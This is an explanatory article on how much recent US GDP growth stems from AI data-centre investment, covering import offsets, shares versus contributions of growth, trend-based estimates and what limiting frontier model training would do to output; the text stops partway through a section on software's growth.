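# How much of recent US GDP growth depends on AI investment, and what restricting frontier AI training would change

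## The argument from growth, and the economics needed to judge it

Since about 2023, American companies have been building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) on a scale with few peacetime precedents. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on the buildings and their computing and communications equipment at roughly $840 billion a year. That is about 2½% of US gross domestic product (GDP), already more than the telecom and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s reached. Over the same period, the economy has grown by about 2% a year. The technical question of how much of that growth came from AI matters politically because several heads of AI companies now want to slow the development of the most capable ("frontier") models, and one objection is that a slowdown would do too much harm to the economy.

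The objection has three premises:

1. Recent US growth depends on AI-related investment.
2. That investment depends on companies continuing to train ever larger frontier models.
3. Restricting frontier training would therefore take the growth away.

The third also assumes that nothing else would replace the lost spending, so it does not follow from the first two alone.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has made the case most plainly in public. On 24 November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he wrote on X that a reversal in AI-related investment would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards", he added, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025). He cited a Wall Street Journal report that such investment had supplied nearly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. By May 2026 he had left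 that post and gone further, saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had been "75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter. Official figures in Bove's *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (2026) come close to that number. Investment in information processing equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the quarter's 2% growth rate.

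Neither statement mentions training. Sacks treats investment and "progress in AI" as the same thing, a step that depends on the second premise. He also took a milder position in September 2026. After Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown, Sacks answered that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible", as NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from growth, because a company that cuts its spending by choice reduces GDP as much as one that makes the same cut under orders. Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, opposed a slowdown that week for a different reason, that China would overtake the United States. Their objection could hold even if the one about growth failed.

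Each premise needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires deciding what counts as AI-related investment, then estimating how much it added to measured growth before and after subtracting imports, and how the economy would have fared without the boom. Published estimates range from almost all of recent growth to roughly none. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, puts the contribution at roughly zero in most quarters. Testing the second requires knowing how much of the spending supports frontier training or depends on its results. The third depends on whether the restriction delays, caps or stops training, and on how the models it delayed or prevented would have affected later output.

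### GDP and the place of imports

GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Statisticians can reach it by adding up spending:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is private investment, which covers business spending on new buildings, equipment and software, plus new homes and additions to inventories. G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. AI is part of every term. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three economists at the Bank of Italy, places data-centre construction and research on chips and models under investment. Chips and servers that cross the border count as exports or imports, and AI services that households and governments buy count in C and G. When a business buys AI services to make something else, the payment is an intermediate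 cost, and it counts towards GDP only through whatever the business sells.

Buying from abroad does not shrink the economy, though the minus sign in front of M is often taken to mean that it does. The St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018) gives the example of a household that buys an imported car for $30,000. Statisticians add $30,000 to consumption and subtract $30,000 as an import, so the effect on GDP is zero. The subtraction removes foreign production that consumption had already included. If the car comes from an American factory and contains $10,000 of imported parts, it adds $20,000 to GDP.

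A server works the same way, with investment in place of consumption. If a cloud company pays $30,000 for a foreign-built server, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP doesn't change. The wages of the electricians who install it do count toward GDP, as does the American-built part of the building that houses it. So a very large purchase can add little to GDP. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, estimates how much of AI spending's contribution to growth is offset by imports, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* reports the result for the last quarter of 2025. AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 of a percentage point to growth, and net imports of the equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. Sacks's 75% matches the investment figures before subtracting imports.

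### Contribution, share and level

A category's *contribution to growth* is the change in spending on it divided by GDP in the previous period, which equals its share of GDP in that period multiplied by its growth rate. In *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, Bivens notes that data centres grew by about 40% in a year but added only 0.04 of a point, because they were just 0.1% of GDP. By his count, all the categories plausibly linked to AI, including power construction and research, come to about 7.7% of GDP. Even if the whole group grew by 10%, it would add less than one point. A smaller category can still contribute more than a larger one if it grows fast enough. In the first quarter of 2026, according to Bove, consumer spending was 68.1% of GDP and contributed 1.08 points, while business investment, a far smaller category, contributed 1.48.

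Figures like these are usually *annualised*, meaning they show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at that quarter's pace. An economy growing at a 2% annualised rate has grown by about half a per cent in the quarter.

A *share of growth* is a contribution divided by total growth. Sacks's figure is one of these, 1.52 points out of 2.0, or 76%. Because some contributions are negative, the positive shares can add up to more than 100%. In that quarter, consumer spending was 54% of growth and business investment was 74%, a total of 128%, while the remaining items together subtracted 0.56 of a point. So even if one component supplied 75% of growth, another could have supplied more than a quarter.

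AI's share of growth also depends on which estimate of GDP growth is used. Bivens used a growth rate of 1.4% for the last quarter of 2025, but by May 2026 the official figure was 0.5% (Suresh, 2026, *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*). The same AI contribution of 0.75 of a point is 54% of growth at the first rate and 150% at the second. A share of growth is also easily mistaken for a share of GDP. Asianet Newsable's account of the November post said AI investment was nearly half of GDP, which would be more than $15 trillion a year, while the trading app Longport correctly reported the figure as nearly half of real GDP *growth*.

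An effect on the *level* of GDP, by contrast, is how much larger the economy is at a given date than it would otherwise have been. Furman, a Harvard economist, has produced well-known figures of both kinds. In September 2025 he calculated that without data centres and information processing technology the economy would have grown at an annualised rate of just 0.1% in the first half of that year (reported in Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). A little over a year later he estimated that the data-centre boom had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3%.

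The two estimates differ because they answer different questions. The 0.1% comes from removing one group of categories from the growth figures and leaving everything else unchanged. The 0.3% compares actual GDP in the third quarter of 2026 with GDP in a simulated economy that never had the boom, where the imported equipment drops out and interest rates and other spending adjust. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, gives the reason for the second approach, which is that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. Sacks's claim about "halting" calls for the second approach, but his evidence, the 75%, comes from the first.

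### Steady spending adds no growth

Because a contribution measures change, heavy spending and a large contribution need not go together. Take an economy with a GDP of 100, where only AI investment ever changes and domestic factories make all the equipment:

| Year | AI investment | All other spending | GDP | Contribution of AI investment to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | – |
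| 2 | 2.5 | 98.0 | 100.5 | +0.5 point |
| 3 | 2.5 | 98.0 | 100.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | −0.5 point |

In year three companies invest as much in AI as in year two, so AI investment adds nothing to growth. GDP stays half a point above where it started but stops rising. In a real economy growing at 2%, the contribution would be slightly more than zero, because keeping AI investment at 2.5% of GDP means raising it by 2% a year, which adds 0.05 of a point. To keep adding half a point every year, AI investment in the table would have to reach 3.0 in year three, 3.5 in year four and 7.0 by year eleven. The effect also levels off in Furman's simulation. If data-centre spending above its earlier trend settles at 1.6% of GDP, the effect on GDP builds from 0.3% to about 0.45% by the end of 2028 and stays there.

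Sacks seems to have missed this point in his forecasts. The May post, in Suresh's fuller account, described AI capital spending as a 2% "tailwind" to GDP growth in 2026, then raised that to 2.5%, and to over 3% for 2027, based on a report from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend a total of $805 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027. Those sums are about 2.4% and 3.3% of a US GDP of roughly $33 trillion, very near the percentages in the post, but they are total spending rather than the increase from the year before. The increase was around $400 billion for 2026, since the bank expected nearly double the 2025 total, and around $300 billion for 2027. These increases are about 1.2% and 0.9% of GDP, before subtracting imports and what these companies build abroad. On Morgan Stanley's forecasts, then, AI spending would contribute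 less to growth in 2027 than in 2026, even though the spending itself would reach a new record.

The effect of a training restriction on growth depends heavily on whether AI investment would level off or fall. A rule that held investment at its present level would end its contribution to growth but leave GDP no lower than before. A fall in investment would subtract from growth in the year it happened, but if investment then stayed at the lower level, its contribution the following year would be zero. Some levelling off would happen without any rule, because no category of spending can take a rising share of GDP for ever.

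### Training, experiments and inference

The second premise ties all this investment to one use of the equipment, which is training. In training, software processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, researchers run many experiments, mostly smaller, to find out which designs and data work. Inference is running the finished model. A data centre does inference every time someone asks a chatbot a question, and this is what customers pay for. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, AI labs earn money mainly from subscriptions and from charging other companies by the million tokens (a token is roughly a word).

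Much the same chips can handle training and inference, because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators speed up. If a rule stopped a company from starting a larger training run, the company could use many of its chips to serve customers instead, provided there was enough demand. The second premise therefore depends mostly on why companies buy the equipment. It holds only if they buy this much because they expect to train bigger models on it, or because they expect those bigger models to attract the customers who will use the rest of it.

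Sacks's own account of why AI matters to the economy relies on inference, the running of trained models. His May post called data centres "token factories" and argued that the code they produce will raise productivity everywhere, adding more to the economy than their construction ever does. A restriction that left existing models in use would let the data centres keep running, but with older models than they would otherwise have had. GDP statistics don't distinguish training from inference, because they record a server as the same investment whether its owner uses it to train models, answer customers' questions or host web pages.

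## What counts as AI-related investment

The US accounts also have no direct line for AI, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles GDP, acknowledges in *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*. Three BEA economists, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), explain why in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. They see AI as a reason companies invest in assets the accounts already list, such as machinery, software and research, rather than as a type of asset itself. BEA has thousands of product categories, including three for different types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but none covers AI alone.

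Anyone estimating total AI-related investment has to combine figures that also include other things, and the choice of figures can change the total severalfold.

### The official categories

Most estimates count some combination of six categories. The sizes below are annual rates, mostly from BEA's *Private fixed investment* series. The research figure comes from the Federal Reserve Board's *Private Domestic Sectors* series, and the data-centre construction figure comes from Bivens's estimate that such construction was 0.1% of GDP.

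| Category | AI spending it covers | Other spending it covers | Latest size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | Servers and the AI chips inside them | Office computers, printers, ordinary servers | $406 billion (Q2 2026) | BEA |
| Communications equipment | Switches and cabling that link chips and data centres | Mobile-phone and broadcasting equipment | Part of a $359 billion group that also includes medical and other instruments (Q4 2025) | BEA |
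| Software | AI models and programs built on them | All other business software | $782 billion (Q4 2025) | BEA |
| Research and development | Work on models and chips | Drug trials, car and aircraft design | $903 billion (Q1 2026) | Federal Reserve Board |
| Data-centre construction | The buildings | Buildings for web hosting and storage | About $30 billion (late 2025) | Bivens |
| Power facilities | Plants and grid connections for data centres | Electricity supply for everyone else | No separate figure for data centres | Soto and colleagues |

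The boom is easiest to see in business spending on computers, which was about $104 billion a year in mid-2017, slightly less than in mid-2000. The annual rate was only $147 billion in the second quarter of 2023, but three years later it was $406 billion. Data centre construction is a much smaller category because most of a data centre's value is in its equipment. It is useful mainly as an early signal, since companies put up the building before they install the equipment.

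Communications equipment is hard to classify as AI-related or not. An AI data centre needs a lot of networking gear, because thousands of chips have to work on one problem together, but the official category also includes equipment for phone networks and broadcasters. Soto and colleagues leave it out of their growth calculation, but they include power facilities, a category that also covers investment unrelated to AI.

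The choice of whether to count software and research affects the totals most. Investment in each is about twice investment in computers, so even modest growth involves large sums. Software investment rose by 10%, or $71 billion, over the course of 2025. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, research investment rose by 12%, or $97 billion, and investment in computers rose by 72%, or $161 billion. An estimate that counts all three categories therefore shows about twice the increase of one that counts computers alone. Growth has continued in BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* series for intellectual property, which combines software, research and entertainment. It reached $482 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 11% more than a year earlier.

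Nobody knows how much of that growth is AI. A drug company's clinical trials and OpenAI's experiments both count as research. The National Science Foundation, whose surveys supply most of BEA's research data, first asked companies about AI in 2019, when 2,590 of them reported spending on it, but it has not asked consistently since. Counting all software and research as AI clearly overstates AI investment, while leaving them out omits the AI labs' own work.

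BEA could separate AI from the rest with a *satellite account*, a set of statistics on a theme that cuts across the usual industries. It used one to estimate that the digital economy made up 10% of GDP in 2022. To make one for AI, the agency would choose the relevant product categories, estimate the AI share of each, and calculate how much those shares add to GDP. Estimating the shares is the hardest step because trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips, and the financial reports of chip makers such as Nvidia may not separate American production from foreign.

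It is also hard to decide which categories to include. The US patent office's definition of AI covers computer vision and speech recognition, and nearly 16% of patent applications already met it in 2018, years before the present boom. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) still treat the scope as an open question, including whether to count data-centre construction.

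In June 2026 BEA's director, Vipin Arora, promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy within the year. Arora (2026) listed data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities that contribute to it, which suggests a broad definition. According to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, the Census Bureau also plans to ask firms what they spend on AI, but in mid-2026 the latest published data from its survey were for 2023.

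### Spending above the earlier trend

One way to keep ordinary office computers out of the total is to assume that spending on them would have carried on much as before, and to attribute everything beyond that to AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, does this in four steps:

1. Divide business investment in computers and peripherals by GDP, quarter by quarter.
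2. Fit a trend to that share over 2015–2022, before the boom.
3. Extend the trend to the present.
4. Subtract the projected share from the actual one, and attribute the difference to AI.

In dollars:

AI spending on computers = (actual share − projected share) × GDP

Investment in computers averaged 0.55% of GDP in 2015 and 0.62% in 2022. Extending a straight line through the annual figures for those eight years gives about 0.66% by the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $220 billion in a $33 trillion economy. Businesses spent $406 billion. By this rough calculation, the method attributes the difference to AI, a little under $190 billion or less than half of computer investment.

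Epoch AI then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of networking equipment, based on company data. Arista had 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025. From that share and Arista's revenue, Epoch AI infers a world market of about $36 billion a year, and it assigns 70% of that, about $25 billion, to the United States. With construction at around $30 billion, the three parts total about $245 billion, or three-quarters of 1% of GDP. That sum mixes figures from different quarters and leaves out InfiniBand, a rival networking technology sold by Nvidia, which Epoch AI also counts.

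There are good reasons to think the excess is mostly AI. Since mid-2023, investment in computers has risen closely in line with net imports of graphics processors and Nvidia's sales to American customers. Brandsaas and co-authors at the Federal Reserve, who used a similar method, also checked the official data against plans for individual projects.

The size of the excess is less certain because it depends on the choice of trend. From 2010 to 2019, the share of GDP going to computers was falling. Extending a line fitted to those years to mid-2026 gives a baseline of about $150 billion, which raises the AI part from under $190 billion to nearly $260 billion. The 2015–2022 trend slopes upward, partly because of the pandemic. Investment in computers rose by a third between the start of 2020 and the end of 2021, then fell back in 2023. If that was a temporary surge in equipment for remote work,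 the 2015–2022 trend is too steep and the estimate of the AI part is too low.

The method also assumes that AI had no effect on spending before 2023 and that nothing else has changed since. Cloud companies were already buying some servers for AI in 2022, and the baseline treats those as ordinary computers. Non-AI spending could also have changed after that. For example, a wave of laptop replacements would make the excess too large, while companies putting off laptop purchases to pay for AI servers would make it too small. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates become less reliable over time as other trends affect the comparison. By late 2026, the projection extended nearly four years past the last year of data it was based on.

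Epoch AI measures everything in current dollars, and notes that real computer investment grows faster than those figures show because chips and servers keep getting better. In the year to the first quarter of 2026, however, real growth was slower, because BEA's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers rose by 5%. About $18 billion of that year's $161 billion increase in computer investment therefore paid for higher prices rather than more computing. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory chips in particular became more expensive.

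### The capital spending of cloud companies

Company accounts seem to measure AI investment more directly, because a handful of firms do most of the buying. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, adds up the capital spending of the five companies in Morgan Stanley's forecast. In 2020 they spent about $97 billion between them. By 2025 the total had passed $400 billion, and here too the projection for 2026 is above $800 billion. That would be roughly twice what all American businesses were spending on computers in the middle of the year, so a large part of it must be for things other than computers, or outside the United States.

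Some of this spending goes on warehouses. Amazon is consistently the largest spender of the group, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment on its books at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. That figure covers everything Amazon has accumulated, so the share of its new spending could well be higher, but counting its whole budget as AI would still overstate AI investment. Some of the money also buys land, which GDP excludes because land isn't produced.

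A good deal of this spending also goes abroad. Epoch AI puts the American share of networking equipment at 70%, in line with its reading of where the large cloud companies invest. If the same share holds for all their capital spending, about $560 billion of the $800 billion is spent in the United States, and the rest adds to other countries' investment.

Leasing distorts the measure in the opposite direction, because the more the companies lease, the more their own figures understate the buildout. When Microsoft rents a data centre from a property developer, the developer makes the investment, and Microsoft's reported purchases of property and equipment don't include it. The national accounts include the building whoever owns it. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that the industry is moving quickly towards leases and joint ventures because its spending is outgrowing the cash it earns, with 2026 the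 first year in which the five companies' capital spending exceeds their combined operating cash flow.

Company spending is still a good guide to whether AI investment is rising or falling. Firms report it every quarter, so a sharp cut would show up quickly. But dividing that spending, $800 billion, by US GDP of $33 trillion would not give AI's share of the economy.

### How a training run enters GDP

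The categories above record purchases. Training also produces something, a model, and GDP can include that as well.

A typical training run starts with a cloud company buying chips. This counts as investment in equipment, but imports offset it in GDP if the chips come from abroad. An AI lab then uses the chips, and training one leading model can take tens of thousands of them. Some labs own their data centres, but many rent capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud providers, as Carollo and colleagues describe. The rent is an intermediate cost for the lab.

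Once training ends, the lab has a model that it will use for months or years. Under BEA's rules, the cost of developing the model can count as investment even though the lab has not sold it. Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that builds its own AI customer-service program. The company does research worth $50 and writes software worth $50. BEA records both as own-account investment, and GDP rises by $100 without any sale. Because such assets have no market price, statisticians generally value them at what they cost to make.

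Take a lab that spends $60 million renting computing and $40 million on staff to produce a model, and has no sales yet. For simplicity, assume that the cloud company buys no inputs of its own. A firm's *value added* is what it produces minus the inputs it buys, and GDP is the sum of value added across firms. The result depends entirely on how statisticians classify the model:

| $ million | Model counts as investment | Model counts as a running cost |
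|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's value added | 60 | 60 |
| Lab's output | 100 | 0 |
| Lab's rented computing | −60 | −60 |
| Lab's value added | 40 | −60 |
| Total added to GDP | 100 | 0 |

The first column appears to count the chips twice. They entered GDP as investment when the cloud company bought them, and the rent on them enters again as part of the cost of the model. This is normal for *gross* domestic product, which doesn't deduct for equipment wearing out. Training can therefore support GDP both by giving companies a reason to buy chips and by creating models that themselves count as investment. Creating models involves no hardware imports at the time, and a restriction on training could reduce this investment even if every chip stayed in use.

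Sources disagree on how much of this spending the official figures count as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that current rules treat most spending on building models, preparing data and testing systems as ordinary operating costs, as in the second column. That seems to conflict with the BEA economists' account, in which both research and in-house software count as investment. The way the data are collected may explain part of the difference. BEA estimates research spending from company surveys, so it includes a training run only if the lab reports the cost as research. For in-house software, statisticians usually start with programmers' pay and add a standard allowance for other costs. Frontier labs spend unusually large amounts on computing per employee, and the allowance could miss much of that spending.

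The boundary is also uncertain for companies that use AI. Highfill and colleagues describe a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding tool and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 counts as an input, and GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added. A licence for several years could instead count as investment. The accounts also can't show how much more the designer produced because of the tool. Any such gain is recorded in the designer's profits, under software.

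Because models are valued at cost, a failed training run adds as much to investment as a successful one with the same budget, and a model twice as capable as its predecessor adds no more if it cost the same. Price indexes should in principle correct for improvements in quality, but Brookings considers the present ones too coarse for AI. The correction could be large. *Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI output, adjusted for what the models can do, grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. The paper offers this estimate as a complement to the national accounts. It does little to show how much GDP growth depends on AI spending, because nearly all of the growth in AI output came from models improving and becoming cheaper to run.

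### The size of the buildout

Furman's $840 billion a year, about 2.5% of GDP, is among the most useful totals for late 2026. It is more than three times the rough total from Epoch AI's method, most likely because it includes ordinary equipment. The official figures for computers, all other information processing equipment and data-centre buildings add up to about $800 billion, without subtracting anything for non-AI use. Even the above-trend spending in Furman's simulation, 1.6% of GDP, is about double the result of Epoch AI's method. A later date and broader coverage of communications equipment probably explain some of the gap, and the choice of trend may explain more.

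The five cloud companies' $800 billion and the 2.5% cover different things and match largely by coincidence, so the first doesn't confirm the second. The $800 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in Europe, while the 2.5% includes computers in American dentists' offices.

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, starts from the physical plant instead. Engineers measure data centres by the electric power they draw. A campus drawing 200 megawatts, as much as about 170,000 American homes use, holds around 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It costs about $8.2 billion:

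| Part of a 200-megawatt campus | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computing equipment, including racks at about $4 million each | $5.6 billion |
| Data-centre facility | $2.2 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion |

This works out to $41 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh then estimates the spending needed to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, with another 118 gigawatts to follow. The total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, which would be a larger share than in the canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecom booms. At $41 billion each, the 183 gigawatts account for about $7.5 trillion. Most of the rest would be early spending on projects that open after 2032.

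Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% is higher than Furman's 2.5% mainly because it is an average over a period that is mostly in the future, while Furman's figure is the rate of spending in 2026. If spending in 2025 and 2026 averaged no more than 2.5% of GDP, the other six years would have to average about 4% for the whole period to average 3.6%. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures cover different spending. Van Nieuwerburgh includes power infrastructure and leaves out ordinary office equipment.

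The projection is best read as what a building programme would cost if companies carried it out. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the AI industry, objects in *How Has AI Changed The Economy?* (2026) that the projection mixes two years of spending with six years of estimates. He also notes that the Wall Street Journal, which ran a chart of it, cautioned that the total might turn out substantially lower. Power connections, financing or demand could each hold the programme back. Spending planned for 2030 is irrelevant to how much recent growth depended on AI. The 2.5% is the better starting point for that question, although it still includes the full price of imported equipment.

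## Contribution to growth before subtracting imports

The buildout contributes to growth through the increase in spending, not its total size. Most of the estimates in the headlines count that entire increase, including spending on imported equipment, so they measure a *gross* contribution.

### The estimates behind the headlines

In September 2025 Furman found that two official categories, information processing equipment and software, made up 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth, as Lichtenberg reports. GDP grew at an annualised rate of about 1.6% in that half-year, according to official figures at the time, so the two categories contributed about 1.5 percentage points and everything else about 0.1.

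Neither category is the same as AI. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that information processing equipment also includes medical instruments and photocopiers. People who repeated the 92% figure often left this out. An article from the Richmond Fed, a regional Federal Reserve bank, gave 92% as the share of growth due to "AI investments" and added that these now contributed more to "overall economic activity" than consumer spending. The second claim can't be right, since consumer spending is about 68% of GDP. It probably goes back to the research firm Renaissance Macro, which estimated in August 2025 that the AI buildout had so far added more dollars to that year's *growth* than consumer spending had.

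Other estimates from the period are lower. Lichtenberg also reports that Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm put the contribution of spending linked to data centres at about one percentage point. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the St. Louis Fed, adds research and data-centre construction to the equipment and software that Furman counted. Using data up to the third quarter of 2025, it puts the share of growth at 39%. This is much smaller than Furman's share despite the broader definition, largely because the economy grew quickly that summer.

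*AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, from the American investment adviser Carson Group, is easier to compare with Furman's figure because it covers the same two categories. Over the four quarters of 2025, those categories contributed an average of 0.8 of a percentage point to average growth of 2.2%, or 36% of it. So the contribution must have been far smaller in the second half of the year than in the first. Tariffs may be part of the reason, because companies rushed to import computers early in 2025 before new tariffs took effect, and some probably brought their investment forward too.

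Knightley avoids much of this quarterly noise by comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2026, all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction together accounted for 50% of growth over the year, while computers and software alone accounted for 44%. These shares have been fairly steady, averaging 47% and 43% over the previous four quarters. Removing the photocopiers and medical instruments changes them only modestly. Neither measure subtracts imports, and Knightley's preferred estimate, which does, is lower.

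### The third quarter of 2026

The newest official figures changed a good deal within a month. On 29 October BEA estimated that the economy had grown at a 3.4% annualised rate between July and September. As Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported, investment in information processing equipment had grown at a rate of 37.4%, software at 9.6% and research at 7.5%. On 25 November BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the growth rate to 4.3%:

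| Annualised growth, after inflation | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| Business investment | 12.7% | 16.1% |
| Business investment in equipment | 20.9% | 21.8% |
| Private domestic demand (consumer spending, business investment and housing) | 4.9% | 5.8% |

Software accounted for much of the upward revision to business investment, mainly because of new data on producer prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). To calculate real investment, BEA divides the dollars companies spent by a price index. If software prices turn out lower than BEA first thought, the same dollars bought more software, and real investment goes up although no company spent more. The revision was therefore mostly not a surge of AI spending that the first release had missed.

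In the second release, investment in intellectual property grew at 13.6%, and software contributed 8.9 points of that, according to Eastmoney's *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (2026), a Chinese news report. Software is a little under half of the category, so its own growth rate must have been around 19%, twice the first estimate.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much Furman's two categories contributed to growth in the third quarter. The estimate multiplies each category's share of GDP by its growth within the quarter, then by four to annualise it. Soto and colleagues use the same method, apart from a small correction for compounding. Information processing equipment was about 2.3% of GDP and grew by 8.3% within the quarter (37.4% annualised), so it contributed about 0.76 of a percentage point. Software was about 2.6% of GDP and grew by about 4.4% within the quarter, so it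 contributed another 0.46. Together they contributed roughly 1.2 points, or 28% of GDP growth.

In the first half of 2025, the same two categories contributed 1.5 points. Their contribution was about a fifth smaller in the summer of 2026, but their share of growth had dropped from 92% to 28%, almost entirely because the rest of GDP grew faster.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated a similar contribution of 1.3 percentage points in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) says the estimate covers AI-related investment and "recent" growth, but doesn't give the investment categories or the period. The period matters because 1.3 points would be 30% of growth in the third quarter but around 60% over the previous four quarters, when growth averaged a little over 2%. Slok may also be counting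 more than investment. A chart from February, Apollo's *The contribution to GDP growth from AI is growing* (2026), includes a note about the share of consumption that comes from people with high incomes, which an estimate of investment alone would not need. Until the method is clear, Slok's figure is weak support for any of the others.

### Why shares of growth mislead

Suppose AI investment contributes one percentage point to growth every quarter. The table shows its share of growth at a growth rate of 1% and at some of the rates BEA has published, including the 0.2% for the end of 2025 that Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*.

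| GDP growth | When | Share from a one-point contribution | Growth from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Q4 2025 | 500% | −0.8 point |
| 1.0% | Hypothetical | 100% | 0 |
| 2.2% | Q2 2026 | 45% | 1.2 points |
| 3.4% | Q3 2026, first release | 29% | 2.4 points |
| 4.3% | Q3 2026, second release | 23% | 3.3 points |

The last two rows describe the same three months. If GDP had shrunk by 0.5%, the share would have been minus 200%, a meaningless figure.

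The share is highest when the rest of the economy is weakest, so someone could get a dramatic number by picking a slow quarter, or play down AI by quoting the third quarter of 2026. Growth looks likely to slow again. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn 2026) cites an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter from the Atlanta Fed's forecasting model. At that rate, a one-point contribution would be 34% of growth, and commentators could report that the economy's dependence on AI had risen by half since the summer.

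Negative contributions distort the shares as well, and the third quarter of 2026 is an extreme case. Eastmoney reports that net exports (exports minus imports) subtracted 3.2 points, because imports rose and exports fell. The other contributions below follow from the published growth rates and each category's approximate share of GDP, and the third row is whatever remains:

| Category | Contribution | Share of growth |
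|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 2.9 points | 67% |
| Business investment and housing | 2.0 points | 47% |
| Inventories and government purchases | 2.6 points | 60% |
| Net exports | −3.2 points | −74% |
| GDP | 4.3 points | 100% |

Consumer spending was equal to two-thirds of growth that quarter. Inventories and government purchases were also well over half, and investment was nearly half. These shares add up to more than 100% because imports have not yet been subtracted. A headline about any one of them would be accurate, but a reader who saw all three would reasonably suspect a mistake.

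### Growth "without" AI

The subtraction that gave Furman's 0.1% can be done for any category of spending. Subtracting consumer spending from growth in the third quarter of 2026 leaves 1.4%. That figure doesn't estimate how fast the economy would have grown if consumer spending had stayed flat, because shops and factories would have laid people off and the Federal Reserve would have reacted. The 0.1% has the same limits, and Furman said that other sectors would probably have grown faster without the boom.

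Growth excluding information processing equipment doesn't cleanly measure how the rest of the economy did, because imports of that equipment are still subtracted. If a cloud company buys one more $30,000 foreign-built server than last year and nothing else changes, GDP stays the same. Removing information processing equipment from the calculation, as Furman did, takes out the $30,000 of investment but leaves the $30,000 subtraction for imports, because net exports are a separate category. "Growth without AI" is then minus $30,000, although every other business in the country produced as much as before.

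This affects any gross estimate when much of the hardware is imported. The newsletter Platypus Economics calculated that AI-related spending accounted for more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters, and that the non-AI part of the economy shrank over the last six months of that period. It mentions imports and warns that the chart does not show what would have happened without the boom. Still, readers are likely to remember the contraction, and some of that contraction, perhaps all of it, came from subtracting imported AI servers from the non-AI part.

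A low remainder can still be informative. In early 2025 consumer spending and housing were sluggish compared with spending on computers, and an economy in which one small category is growing this much faster than the others is more exposed if companies cut back on it. The gross contribution is a reasonable guide to how much demand would initially disappear, but not to how much of that demand was for American production.

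### How much of it is new

A gross contribution also includes the ordinary growth that a pre-boom trend would have given, and for software the correction is large. Carson Group gives software's growth in 2025 as 14% after inflation, compared with 9% a year between 2010 and 2024. Software was about 2.4% of GDP at the start of 2025:

- At 14%, software contributed about 0.34 of a point.
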